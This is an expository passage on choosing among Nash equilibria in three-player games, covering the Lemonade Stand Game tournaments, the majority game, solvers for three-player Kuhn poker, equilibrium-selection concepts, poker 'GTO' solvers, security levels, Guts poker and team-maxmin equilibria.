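Brown and Sandholm use a simple game to illustrate the problem. Three players simultaneously pick points on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced. Rotating all three positions by the same angle produces another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and every point on the ring belongs to one of them. A player who computes an equilibrium therefore still has no reason to pick one point over another. If the players choose independently and at random, the probability that they will be exactly evenly spaced is zero.

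*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes tournaments in which computer programs play a version of the game with twelve spots, arranged like the hours on a clock. Three lemonade sellers each choose a spot, and customers go to the nearest stand. A seller earns, in dollars, the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next one anticlockwise. If exactly two sellers share a spot, they get $6 each and the third gets $12. If all three share a spot, they get $8 each. The total is always $24, so subtracting $8 from each payoff makes the game zero-sum. The same three programs play 100 rounds and see one another's positions after each round.

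With twelve spots, even spacing is no longer the only kind of equilibrium. In *EA2*, Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues fix one seller's spot and count 53 equilibria without randomisation among the 144 possible placements of the other two. Three sellers choosing at random would reach an equilibrium 37% of the time, but a seller's payoff in it could range from 6 to 12. The most important equilibria are those in which two sellers stand opposite each other. The third then gets 6 wherever they stand, and the pair share 18. Outside equilibrium, a seller with the other two on the adjacent spots gets only 2.

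### What won the tournaments

Nine teams entered in December 2009 and nine in November 2010. Under the rules, published as *The Lemonade Stand Game* (2012), teams could not discuss the game with one another, but their programs could collude if they worked out how during play. In a preliminary trial, a program that never moved had beaten a range of sophisticated ones.

Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2011), in *Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies*, explain why standing still works. A predictable player is easy to beat in most zero-sum games but is a good partner in this one, because an opponent who moves to the opposite spot can expect 9 per round. The player who stands still can expect the same, and both players' gains come from the third player's losses.

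The winner in 2009 was EA2, a program by Sykulski and colleagues. They began by calculating the average payoffs of three simple strategies: staying put, moving opposite the spot an opponent just used, and picking spots at random.

| The two opponents | Staying put | Following | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stays put, one is random | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| One follows, one is random | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Both stay put | 8 | 9 | 8 |
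| Both follow | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| One stays put, one follows | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |

Since neither staying nor following is always better, EA2 stood still for the first five rounds, measured how closely each opponent's behaviour resembled the two types, and then stayed or followed accordingly. If the other two had already paired up, it tried to separate them, first by taking the same position as one of them and then by moving away to make partnering with it more attractive.

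EA2 averaged 8.62 per round, while a program that chose at random came last with 6.99. Sykulski and colleagues also tested EA2 against ten pairs of opponents, and its average fell below 8 against only one pair, to 6.84. One opponent in that pair nearly always stood still, and the other moved opposite it before EA2 could.

Zinkevich and colleagues counted how often two programs stood opposite each other. This happened in 67.6% of rounds in the first tournament, leaving out one very slow program, and 96.7% in the second, compared with the 22.9% that random play would produce. Programs written by separate teams can therefore settle on an equilibrium without prior agreement, at least when they can see every move and have 100 rounds to adjust. They still compete to avoid being the player who gets the payoff of 6.

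Which program wins that competition depends on the other entrants. Wunder and colleagues reran both tournaments with two programs of their own. One quickly moved opposite the steadier opponent, while the other was more patient and usually waited for somebody else to move. The quick program came first against the 2009 entrants but tenth out of eleven against the 2010 entrants, which were more patient. The patient program came fifth against the 2009 entrants and first against those of 2010. Chapman, in *Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game*, draws a similar lesson from the early success and later failure of the EA2 team's entries, that it matters more for a model of the opponents to predict well than to be realistic.

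### The majority game

In the Lemonade Stand Game, different equilibria give the same player different payoffs, and strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. In a simpler game, each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the strategies still may not combine into one. Each of three players chooses 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the player in the minority gets −1. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Securing Equal Share* that von Neumann and Morgenstern used a three-player majority game to show how different three-player games are from two-player ones.

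Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would be in the minority. Everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium for the same reason. To find the others, suppose that a player's two opponents choose 1 with probabilities p and q. Choosing 1 rather than 0 then changes the player's expected payoff by

pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

A player is willing to randomise only if this is zero. For all three players to randomise, each pair of probabilities must add to 1, so all three must be 1/2. If only one or two players randomised, at least one player would gain by changing strategy. The game therefore has exactly three equilibria, and each gives every player an expected payoff of zero.

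No player has any reason to prefer one of these equilibria to another, but a player who picks a different one from the others can lose. A player who chooses 0 while the others choose 1 loses 1, even though all three are using equilibrium strategies. A player who tosses a coin against the same opponents loses 1/2 on average. If all three toss coins to decide which equilibrium to follow, they are playing the third equilibrium, and nobody loses on average. A player is at risk when the other two share a habit that the player does not know about.

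### Ways to agree on an equilibrium

If Ann and Bob could talk, their problem would mostly disappear, because both would rather meet than miss each other. In a zero-sum game, no equilibrium is better than another for everybody, so talking cannot help the players find one they all prefer. In three-player Kuhn poker, for example, the first and third players want opposite things from the second. Two players can still gain by talking privately. In the majority game, two players who secretly agree on a number win 1/2 each whenever the third chooses the other number. Poker players call this collusion, and the rules forbid it.

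Players can share a convention without communicating. If they all used the same published solution, their strategies would form an equilibrium, and nobody could gain by being the only one to deviate. But using a solver is not enough to create such a convention, because different algorithms can find different equilibria. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) compared algorithms on two-player zero-sum games with many equilibria. In ordinary Kuhn poker, CFR+, a widely used algorithm that averages strategies over many rounds of self-play, found an equilibrium in which the first player bluffs with about 7% of jacks. R-NaD, which pulls each new strategy towards a reference strategy, found one in which the figure was 18%. Changing R-NaD's starting reference moved this figure between 8% and 18%. On random two-player games that both algorithms solved, R-NaD always found the most random equilibrium,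 while CFR+ found a less random one 94% of the time.

With two players, these differences don't affect the guarantee. Leal did not test three-player games, but in three-player Kuhn poker even a single algorithm gave different solutions from different random seeds. A workable convention would have to specify a particular solution, or at least an algorithm with its starting point and any random seed. Everyone at the table would also have to know and follow it. Even then, an equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by deviating alone. If all three players in the majority game have agreed on 0, any two of them can gain by switching to 1 together.

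Commitment worked in the Lemonade Stand Game because everybody could see who was standing still. It was also risky, because two opponents who stand on either side of an immobile seller earn 11 each and leave the seller with 2. They do better this way than by letting the seller join a pair. Programs rarely tried this. At least one player received less than 6 in 14.8% of rounds in the first tournament and 1.6% in the second, compared with 41.7% under random play.

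If several players each try to commit to a strategy, they can all end up worse off. *A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning* (Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues, 2012), which describes the program that won the 2011 tournament, compares such situations with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who always goes straight teaches the other to swerve, but two such drivers crash. In Billingham's simplified poker game, the first two players have a similar conflict because each wants the other to make the optional calls.

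A poker strategy is also harder to reveal than a spot on a clock face. Opponents need many hands to estimate how often a player bluffs, especially when folded cards stay hidden, and the player can change that frequency at any time. In three-player Kuhn poker, the second player has no reason to commit to a particular bluffing frequency, since every frequency in the equilibrium range gives that player the same payoff.

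Symmetry seems to be a more principled way to choose an equilibrium, since Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has one in which all players use the same strategy. Ge and colleagues reply that this is of little use to an individual player, who has no reason to assume that the others are following that equilibrium. In the majority game, all three equilibria are also symmetric in this sense. Requiring players to treat the two numbers alike as well would leave only the coin toss, but a player who tosses a coin still loses 1/2 on average to two opponents who have settled on the same number.

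### Rotating the seats

A single hand of poker is not symmetric, because players act in turn. Ge and colleagues point out that any game becomes symmetric if the players draw their roles at random. Poker players change position from hand to hand, which solves part of the problem. Suppose A, B and C play three-player Kuhn poker, moving round one seat after each hand, and everyone always follows the same equilibrium. Each player then earns u₁ + u₂ + u₃ over three hands, which is zero, so the choice of equilibrium does not affect anyone's long-run average.

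The payoffs may not even out if the players have different habits. Whoever sits second chooses the bluffing frequency b, and in the simplest equilibria the first and third players can use the same strategies whatever it is. Let each player have their own fixed value: b_A, b_B and b_C. If they sit in the order A, B, C, then A is first when B is second, and third when C is second. Over three hands A earns

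−(1/2 + b_B)/24 − 1/48 + (1 + b_C)/24 = (b_C − b_B)/24.

A's average result depends on the difference between the two opponents' habits, not on A's own. If B bluffs a quarter of the time and C never bluffs, A loses an average of 1/96 of a chip every three hands, even though all three players are following an equilibrium in every hand.

Drawing seats at random before each hand removes this effect, because when B is second, A sits first and third equally often. But random seating does not help if players change their strategy according to who sits where. When B is second, B can choose b = 0 if A sits first and b = 1/4 if A sits third. If A does the same for B, C loses 1/288 of a chip per hand on average, or about a third of a chip per hundred hands.

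The players' strategies still form an equilibrium in each hand, so A and B lose nothing by helping each other, and C cannot gain by deviating. When C sits second, C's choice of b only moves money between A and B.

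## The view that optimal play is an equilibrium, properly chosen

People who write poker programs usually start from an equilibrium, as Ganzfried (2022) notes in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*. This makes sense because, if the same skilled players meet for months and their strategies do not form an equilibrium, at least one of them could earn more by changing and should eventually find out how. Habits that last should therefore form an equilibrium, or nearly. Players in equilibrium could even announce their strategies in advance and still do best by keeping to them, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* points out. On this view, optimal play still means playing an equilibrium, and the conflicts between equilibria call for a good way of choosing one.

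The argument works only if players occasionally try every action, because they learn only from situations that occur. In three-player Kuhn poker, a first player who never opens with a bet won't discover that the others call too rarely with the king, so play could settle for a long time on strategies that are not an equilibrium.

If it does work, two tasks remain: finding equilibria and choosing among them.

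### Why equilibria are hard to find

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium gives no fast way to find one. With three players, the problem is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Each can be pictured as an enormous number of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into and one arrow out of each point. If a point has an arrow out but none in, the path from it must end somewhere, and that end is a solution. Following the arrows always works, but the path may be astronomically long. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* reports that most researchers think no such method exists.

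The problem is already this hard in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and adding a dummy player like Carol turns any of them into a three-player zero-sum game, so the third player is not really the source of the difficulty. The problem remains hard even if an approximate equilibrium is acceptable. But these results concern the worst cases, so a particular poker game may still be manageable.

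### How the exact solvers work

Ganzfried's 2025 method and its 2026 successor both start by describing strategies more compactly. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player has 16 information sets with two actions each, so each player has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 complete plans. The *sequence form* lists only the sequences of actions that a player can take with a given card, such as checking with a king and then calling. There are 32 of these, plus an empty sequence for a player who has not yet acted. A strategy gives each sequence a probability, and these probabilities must be consistent. For example, the probabilities of check-then-call and check-then-fold must add up to the probability of checking.

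A player's expected payoff is then a sum of terms of the form

xᵢ · yⱼ · zₖ · u(i, j, k),

where xᵢ, yⱼ and zₖ are the probabilities of one sequence for each player, and u(i, j, k) is the payoff when those sequences meet, weighted by the odds of the deal. If two players' strategies are fixed, this is linear in the third player's probabilities, so finding a best response is a linear programme. In an equilibrium, all three strategies must be best responses at once.

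The method writes this as a set of equations. Each sequence gets a *slack* r, which measures how much the player loses by ending with that action rather than the best alternative. A slack can't be negative, and it must satisfy the *complementarity condition*

xᵢ · rᵢ = 0.

Either the player never uses the sequence, or using it earns as much as the best alternative. A third player who bluffs with a queen half the time uses both options, so both slacks must be zero and the player must be indifferent between them. The equations also contain a value for each information set, which is roughly what the player can still earn from that point. In all, three-player Kuhn poker gives 249 unknowns: 33 sequence probabilities, 33 slacks and 17 values for each player.

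Many of the equations multiply one unknown by another. This makes the problem *nonconvex*, meaning that a point halfway between two solutions need not be a solution, so ordinary linear methods fail. Ganzfried uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that can handle such products. Gurobi first replaces each product with looser linear limits, which depend on the ranges of its two factors. If even this looser problem has no solution, those ranges contain no equilibrium and the solver discards them. Otherwise it splits one of the ranges in two and repeats the process on each half, where the limits are tighter.

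In 2025 this took 2.47 seconds on a version of the game without obviously bad actions such as folding the ace. The established Gambit solver took 43 seconds and gave a less precise answer. On the full game, Ganzfried's program found nothing in 24 hours.

The slacks and values were part of the trouble. They had no upper limits, so the looser problem told the solver very little about products that contained them. Ganzfried's 2026 paper proves that limits exist. No slack needs to exceed the difference between the best and worst possible results of a hand, which is 4 − (−2) = 6 chips, and a similar argument limits every value to 170. More detailed calculations give tighter limits for individual sequences and information sets. Ganzfried tried every combination on the full game, with these solving times in seconds:

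| | No limit on values | Simple limit on values | Tighter limits on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on slacks | none found in 300 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Simple limit on slacks | 1.8 | 16.3 | 2.6 |
| Tighter limits on slacks | 13.5 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

All eight versions with some limit found an equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a trillionth of a chip by deviating. Their order by speed means little because each was timed on a single run. Tighter limits did not reliably help, and the fastest version used only the simple limit on values.

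### Beyond four cards

When the deck grew from four cards to five, an improved version of the exact method failed to solve the game in eight hours, according to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026). Billingham's curve-following method reached larger decks, but it is not a general way to find equilibria from scratch. With six or more cards, Billingham found equilibria with a new kind of play, in which a player bets a middling card to bluff one opponent while hoping the other calls.

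Projected exploitability descent approximates an equilibrium instead of computing one exactly. The algorithm starts from a strategy profile and calculates how much each player could gain with a best response. It then adjusts all three strategies slightly in the direction that most reduces the sum of these gains, makes the sequence probabilities consistent again, and repeats. The sum is zero only in an equilibrium. Because the problem is nonconvex, the algorithm can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't an equilibrium, so it isn't guaranteed to get close to one.

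Anyone can check how good the result is, though, by calculating its *best-response gap*, the most that any one player could gain by deviating from it. This requires only a linear programme for each player. In the five-card game, 20,000 steps of the algorithm, which reduces the sum of the players' gains, left a gap of 0.0016 chips. Reducing the gap directly left 0.0236 chips, because the gap depends only on the player with the most to gain and so changes less smoothly.

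Ganzfried compared the new algorithm with fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization, two older algorithms that learn by repeated play against themselves. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the others' average play so far. Both older algorithms improved faster at first, and in the six-card game they stayed ahead throughout. In the five-card game, counterfactual regret minimization later got worse and fictitious play's results fluctuated, while the new algorithm improved almost steadily. Running fictitious play for 1,000 rounds and then switching to the new algorithm gave the best results, bringing the gap below 0.0001.

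A small gap means the players have little reason to deviate from this profile, but it isn't a reason to choose this profile over another. In three-player Kuhn poker, every equilibrium in the known range has a gap of zero.

### Choosing by dominance and symmetry

*A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, tries to give a procedure that picks exactly one equilibrium in every finite game, so that rational players working separately would arrive at the same answer.

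Harsanyi and Selten prefer an equilibrium that is better for everyone, which they call *payoff-dominant*. If there is none, they prefer the one that is safer for players who are unsure what the others will choose, which they call *risk-dominant*. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 3 if they meet at the opera, 0 if they go there alone, and 2 if they go to the match, whether or not the other comes. The opera is payoff-dominant. But if Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to go to either, she expects 1.5 from the opera and 2 from the match, so the match is risk-dominant. To apply the idea to larger games, Harsanyi and Selten start with a shared guess about how everyone will play. The players choose best responses to the guess, then adjust them as the strategies they actually choose gradually replace the guess, until what they expect matches what they choose.

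Payoff dominance would give all players a reason to choose the same equilibrium, but it can't help in a zero-sum game such as poker. The selection then works only if the players accept the rest of the theory, and accepting it can leave them worse off. In the original game, where Ann prefers the opera and Bob the match, swapping both the people and the venues leaves the game unchanged. A theory that treats equivalent options alike therefore has to select the equilibrium in which Ann and Bob randomise, although each would do better by meeting at the other's favourite place. It likewise has to select the coin toss in the majority game.

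Gambit's solver follows a similar path. It starts with players who choose at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to their payoffs, until they are almost playing best responses. In three-player Kuhn poker, this path led to the equilibrium in which the second player's bluffing frequency, b, is 0.16. Players who do not use the same program have no reason to prefer 0.16 to 0.15.

### Choosing by resistance to mistakes

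Selten had earlier proposed a different test, *trembling-hand perfection*. Suppose every player takes each available action by mistake with some tiny probability. An equilibrium passes the test if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. The test removes strategies that make sense only because certain situations never arise.

It often leaves many equilibria. In Ganzfried's two-player poker example, each player antes half a dollar. The first player gets a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and may check, bet $1 or bet $2. The second player can then call or fold. In equilibrium, the first player bets $2 with every winning hand and two-thirds of losing hands, and the second player calls that bet a third of the time. The first player never bets $1, but the second player's strategy must still include a response to that bet, and calling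 it with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 gives an equilibrium.

All of these equilibria are trembling-hand perfect. The definition allows the first player to mistakenly bet $1 twice as often with winning hands as with losing ones. Calling and folding are then equally good, so the second player may call with any probability in the range.

Ganzfried's alternative, *observable perfect equilibrium*, assumes only the mistake that the second player has seen. The first player has bet $1 and otherwise plays as well as possible. If the second player calls with probability α, the bet costs the first player 2/3 − α with a winning hand, compared with betting $2, and 2α − 1 with a losing hand, compared with checking. A first player who has to make the mistake somewhere will make it with the hand that costs less. If that were always the same hand, the second player would know what it was, and would always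 call or always fold. The two costs must therefore be equal:

2/3 − α = 2α − 1, so α = 5/9.

With either hand, this choice also guarantees the second player a gain of 1/9 of a dollar from the mistake, the most that any equilibrium strategy can guarantee.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to choose, because any equilibrium strategy keeps its guarantee. Ganzfried suggests using the concept with more players as well, but proves that such an equilibrium exists, and shows how to compute it, only for two-player zero-sum games. In three-player Kuhn poker, the concept could help players decide how to answer an opening bet from the first player, which is always a mistake in the known equilibria. But it can't determine how often the second player should bluff, because when everyone does only what the equilibrium allows, there is no mistake to take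 into account, and every equilibrium meets the concept's requirements.

### Choosing by what players can learn

Players may also reach an equilibrium by gradually adjusting their strategies, without any theory of which equilibrium to choose. If they do, an equilibrium they would drift away from is a poor candidate for optimal play. Opponents have a reason to adjust this way even if they have never heard of the method, because each adjustment raises their own payoff.

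Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, uses a weak version of the idea, calling an equilibrium *learnable* if at least one process of this kind brings players back to it from every nearby starting point. Except in games with exact coincidences among the payoffs, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. Earlier work showed that every learnable equilibrium has index +1. Du proves that in symmetric two-player games every equilibrium with index +1 is also learnable, so learnability removes roughly half of the equilibria in these games. Trembling-hand perfection and similar tests rarely remove any in games without such coincidences.

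Ann and Bob's two ways of meeting each have index +1, and the equilibrium in which they randomise has index −1. Requiring an equilibrium to be learnable therefore rules out the one that symmetry selects. It leaves both meeting places possible, and which one Ann and Bob reach depends on the strategies they start with.

The majority game has the same conflict. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies games with any number of players, each of whom knows only their own payoffs and adjusts to improve them. It examines when players who start near an equilibrium with randomised strategies will stay near it under a broad class of learning rules, and proves that this kind of stability requires a form of collective rationality. An equilibrium is not stable if there is some small joint change after which every player earns more than they would have by keeping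 their old strategy while the others changed.

The coin toss in the majority game fails this test. If all three players choose 1 slightly more often than 0, each does better than they would by tossing a fair coin while the other two lean towards 1. The more they lean towards 1, the more each gains by leaning further, until they all choose 1. The total payoff is always zero, so they end up no better off, but none of them has a reason to return to the coin toss.

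Learnability in Du's sense would be too strict for three-player Kuhn poker. Every equilibrium in the known range has others arbitrarily close to it, and players who start at one of those have no reason to move. No equilibrium in the range therefore attracts all its neighbours, so none is learnable. Some might be stable in So and Ma's weaker sense, but their paper does not examine poker.

A learning process can be designed to select among equilibria. In Yang and Wu (2025), *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, each player holds a belief about the others' strategies, plays a near-best response to it, and occasionally tests it against what the others have done. A player whose belief fails the test picks a new one at random. Players sometimes do this even when the belief passes, more often when their payoffs are low, so play leaves an equilibrium sooner if someone does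 badly in it. Yang and Wu prove that if everyone follows this process, and the random changes of belief are rare enough, play will nearly always be at approximate equilibria that are best for the worst-off player.

In the known equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, the first player never does better than the second and loses least when b is 0, so the rule would select b = 0. The third player would prefer b = 1/4 and could push for it by always being more easily dissatisfied than the other two. Yang and Wu show that the process then favours the equilibria that are best for that player. The players therefore have a reason to change the settings of the process as well as to take part in it.

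### Cautious strategies in three-player Kuhn poker

Szafron and colleagues take a more practical approach, looking for the strategy that gives each player the best guaranteed payoff. They assume that all three players choose strategies from the known family, though not necessarily from the same equilibrium. The first player has no choice to make. The second player should bluff equally often with the jack and the queen, because this avoids the losing calls with the queen without giving up any payoff. The third player should never bluff with the jack, and so should bluff with half of all queens, which guarantees a payoff of 1/24.

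The third player's rule is less important than it looks. Let j and q be the second player's probabilities of bluffing with the jack and the queen after a check, c the probability that the second player later calls with a queen, and s the third player's probability of bluffing with the jack. For strategies from the family, the formula in the proof simplifies to

24u₃ = 1 + (1 − 2s)q + 2sj + 2c(1 − q)(1 − 2s).

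Since s is at most 1/2, no term can be negative. The third player is therefore sure of at least 1/24 with any split of the bluffs between the jack and the queen. The rule adds protection against calls with the queen, because if the third player never bets a jack, an opponent who calls with a queen must be facing an ace. But a third player who bluffs only with the queen misses some profit when the second player bluffs mainly with the jack and rarely calls with the queen.

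Both rules also allow more than one equilibrium. The second player can bluff equally often with both cards at b = 0 or at b = 1/4, so the first player's average loss can still vary by half. The rules also don't specify how the second and third players should divide the calls made with a king against an opening bet.

### An equilibrium program in a tournament

Opponents who have never studied the family are a harder test. In *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018), Sam Ganzfried, Austin Nowak and Joannier Pinales played an equilibrium strategy against ten programs from a class project. The students used neural networks, hand-written rules, models of their opponents and counterfactual regret minimization. The researchers left out an eleventh program, which was very slow and played badly. They followed the advice of Szafron and colleagues for their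 own program and tested two versions, with b = 0 and b = 1/4.

Every group of three programs played 3,000-hand matches in all six seating orders, with the same cards dealt to the same seats each time to reduce the effect of luck. They played ten matches in each order, so each program played 8.1 million hands. The equilibrium program came first with a score of 281,000. The next three scored 254,000, 232,000 and 225,000, and the last-place program scored −956,000. If these scores are in chips, the winner averaged 0.035 chips per hand and the runner-up 0.031.

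Both versions scored 2.81, so the choice between the two ends of the equilibrium range made almost no difference against this field. As printed, the version with b = 1/4 is not quite an equilibrium because it calls an opening bet with every king. The equilibrium family allows calling with at most 15/16 of them, so a first player could gain slightly by betting an ace.

The result shows that an equilibrium strategy can do well against opponents that are not playing an equilibrium, but it is weak evidence that equilibrium play is optimal. Two very weak programs account for about four-fifths of all losses, so the ranking depends largely on which program won the most from them. The scores also contain an unexplained error. They should add up to zero because the game is zero-sum, but they add up to −1.77, more than six times the winner's lead. Finally, the tournament didn't include a program that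 was given its opponents' strategies and played a best response to them, so it can't show how much more the equilibrium program could have won.

### What poker players mean by "GTO"

Poker players call equilibrium play "GTO", short for "game theory optimal", but they often define it in a way that fits only two players. For example, *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (Yi and Yi, 2025) describes GTO as a balanced strategy that no opponent can profitably exploit, and applies the term to games with up to six players. Its reference strategy for three to six players is a formula that Yi and Yi wrote, not the solution to a game. The formula sets the probabilities of actions from a hand's chance of winning, the betting round and the type of shared cards on the table.

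Some poker writers are more careful. David Sklansky, in *GT-NO*, says that GTO play is usually beatable with more than two players. He thinks a player who follows its principles will still nearly always have an advantage, and that one who exploits opponents' mistakes will nearly always have a bigger one. Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory And Poker Solvers* warns that an equilibrium may not be optimal. Its example is a group of players who all go to the worse of two casinos. Nobody gains by going to the better one alone, because there would be no game, but everyone would gain if they all moved. This can't happen within a poker game without a house fee, because the players can't all gain at once.

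Players study GTO with programs called solvers. A user gives the solver the hands each player might hold, their chip counts and the bet sizes to consider. The solver returns a strategy as close to equilibrium as those inputs allow, as PokerSkill's *Poker solver* explains. In Texas hold'em, players bet on two private cards and then bet again as five shared cards appear, beginning with three at once (the flop). Poker Academy's *GTO Postflop Solver*, for example, handles the flop and later rounds for two players, with up to five bet sizes and three raises.

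This restriction matters less after the flop, because often only two players remain by then. They are competing for a fixed pot, so whatever one wins the other loses, and the two-player guarantee applies. But it applies only if the user has given the solver the right bet sizes and the right set of possible hands for each player. The hands a player could still hold on the flop depend on the first betting round, when everyone was involved and there was no such guarantee.

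Some solvers do cover the first round with many players, but they simplify it. GTO Wizard, a popular training site, offers one for up to nine players. A user complained in *Ultra multiway tool needs to allow for overcalls*, a post on the site's feedback board, that after one player raises and another calls, the tool doesn't let most of the remaining players call too, although they often do in real games. The reply was that the solver could handle at most three players after the flop.

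## The view that optimal play is the best guarantee against every opponent

Every method of choosing an equilibrium relies on the other players choosing the same one. A player who cannot predict the others' strategies can instead find the worst result that each of their own strategies could bring, and use the strategy whose worst result is best. The player will then do at least that well even if the opponents follow a different equilibrium, make mistakes or work together.

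Schmid points out that chess players naturally prefer the move with the best guaranteed result. If one move wins a pawn whatever the reply, and another wins a rook against nearly every reply but loses the queen to one, a careful player takes the pawn. This reasoning leads to the equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, but with three players it can lead to strategies that aren't equilibrium strategies.

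### The security level with several opponents

Player i's security level has the same definition with any number of players:

vᵢ = max over σᵢ of min over σ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

Here σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of all the other players. Player i commits to a strategy σᵢ, and the others then choose the strategies that give player i the lowest payoff.

In the majority game, the odd one out loses 1 and the other two win 1/2 each. Suppose a player chooses 1 with probability p. If both opponents choose 0, the player loses p on average, and if both choose 1, the player loses 1 − p. If the opponents choose different numbers, the player is in the majority and wins 1/2. The worst average loss is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p. Flipping a fair coin minimizes this loss, so the security level is −1/2, although every equilibrium gives every player 0.

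Who commits first matters here, although by the minimax theorem it makes no difference with two players. Ge and colleagues prove that if the opponents commit first and randomise independently, a player who knows their probabilities can always average at least 0. For example, if each opponent tosses their own coin, they choose different numbers half the time, and the player averages 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/4 × 1 = 0 with either choice.

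But if the opponents toss one coin and both choose the number it shows, the player averages −1/2 even when the player knows the plan. A shared coin lets the pair act as a single opponent, so the minimax theorem applies again and both orders give −1/2. Opponents who know the player's strategy don't need the coin, because some deterministic pair of choices always does the most damage.

Knowing that the opponents act independently does not always help. Ge and colleagues also consider a minority game, which reverses the payoffs so that the odd one out wins 1 and the others lose 1/2 each. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the player loses 1/2 whatever they choose. Every strategy has the same worst result, so the player cannot choose between strategies by comparing their guarantees.

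### Guts poker

Guts is a poker game in which everyone antes, looks at their hand, and then holds or drops at the same time. A player who holds alone takes the pot. If several hold, the best hand takes the pot, and each of the other holders pays an amount equal to that pot. These payments form the pot for another deal, which everyone plays. If everyone drops, they play again for the same pot.

Castronova, Chen and Zumbrun (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Guts Poker*, treat a hand as a random number between 0 and 1. A strategy is then a threshold, and the player holds with any hand above it. Suppose that all n players use the threshold p and one of them has a hand exactly at p. If everyone else drops, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹, holding earns n − 1 antes more than dropping. If anyone else holds, it costs n − 1 antes more, because the player pays n antes into the next pot and an equal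 share of that payment is worth only one. Holding and dropping are equally good when

pⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2.

With three players, the threshold p is about 0.707, so each player holds with the best 29% of hands. If all three do this, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. A player using this threshold is also guaranteed to average at least zero against two opponents who both use the same strategy, whatever it is.

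Equilibrium play does not protect a player from losing when the opponents play differently. Suppose one opponent holds every hand and the other holds only the best 9%. A player with the equilibrium threshold then loses 0.107 antes per round, according to the payoff formulas that Castronova and colleagues derive. The reckless opponent wins 0.51 and the cautious one loses 0.40, so they would need to share their winnings for the arrangement to be worthwhile for both.

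The player can limit the loss by holding more often. According to the same formulas, a threshold of about 0.644 keeps the loss below 0.6% of an ante per round, whatever thresholds the opponents use. The equilibrium strategy's worst loss is almost twenty times as large, so the best guarantee comes from a different strategy.

No strategy can guarantee breaking even, because Castronova and colleagues construct a plan for the two opponents that beats every strategy. In 83% of rounds, both opponents hold slightly more often than in equilibrium, which beats a player whose threshold is far from theirs. In the other 17%, one holds every hand and the other holds only strong hands, which beats a player who stays near the equilibrium. The allies win at least 0.4% of an ante per round. They must change tactics together, but they don't need to see each other's cards. The symmetric equilibrium also exists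 with any larger number of players, and a coalition of all the other players can still beat it.

### Team-maxmin equilibrium

In 1997, Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied the same problem from the coalition's side, using a team whose members all receive the same payoff and face a single adversary. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, the members choose independent strategies that together guarantee the team as much as possible. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), von Stengel and Koller showed that no other equilibrium is better for the team. This gives the members a reason to choose the same equilibrium, but only because they share a goal, which poker players normally do not.

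Teams can often do better by coordinating. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) compares teams that act independently, teams that share a random signal before play, and teams that can also communicate during play. In poker, the second kind of team would make a secret plan beforehand, and players in the third could also tell each other their cards.

In the majority game, two allies can guarantee a total of 0 if they randomise independently and 1/2 if they share a coin. On a scale where the team's worst possible result is 0 and its best is 1, these totals become 1/3 and 2/3, so the coin doubles the team's value. The 2017 paper gives a limit for simultaneous-move games with n players and m actions each, where a shared signal can multiply the team's value by at most mⁿ⁻². In the majority game this limit is 2, which the shared coin reaches.

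*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes a team with a shared plan as one coordinator who plays for every member. The coordinator has to forget one member's card when acting for another. Treating the team as one player makes the game two-player and zero-sum, and its value to the lone player equals that player's security level.

Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, calculated this value for several small games. Their algorithm begins with a few joint plans and uses a linear programme to find the best way of randomising among them. It then searches for the joint plan that would improve the result most, adds it, and repeats until no new plan helps. In three-player Kuhn poker this takes less than a tenth of a second. The results are in chips per hand:

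| Seat | Security level | Known equilibria | Upper limit for any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.0379 | −0.0313 to −0.0208 | −0.0152 |
| Second | −0.0265 | −0.0208 | −0.0038 |
| Third | 0.0417 | 0.0417 to 0.0521 | 0.0644 |

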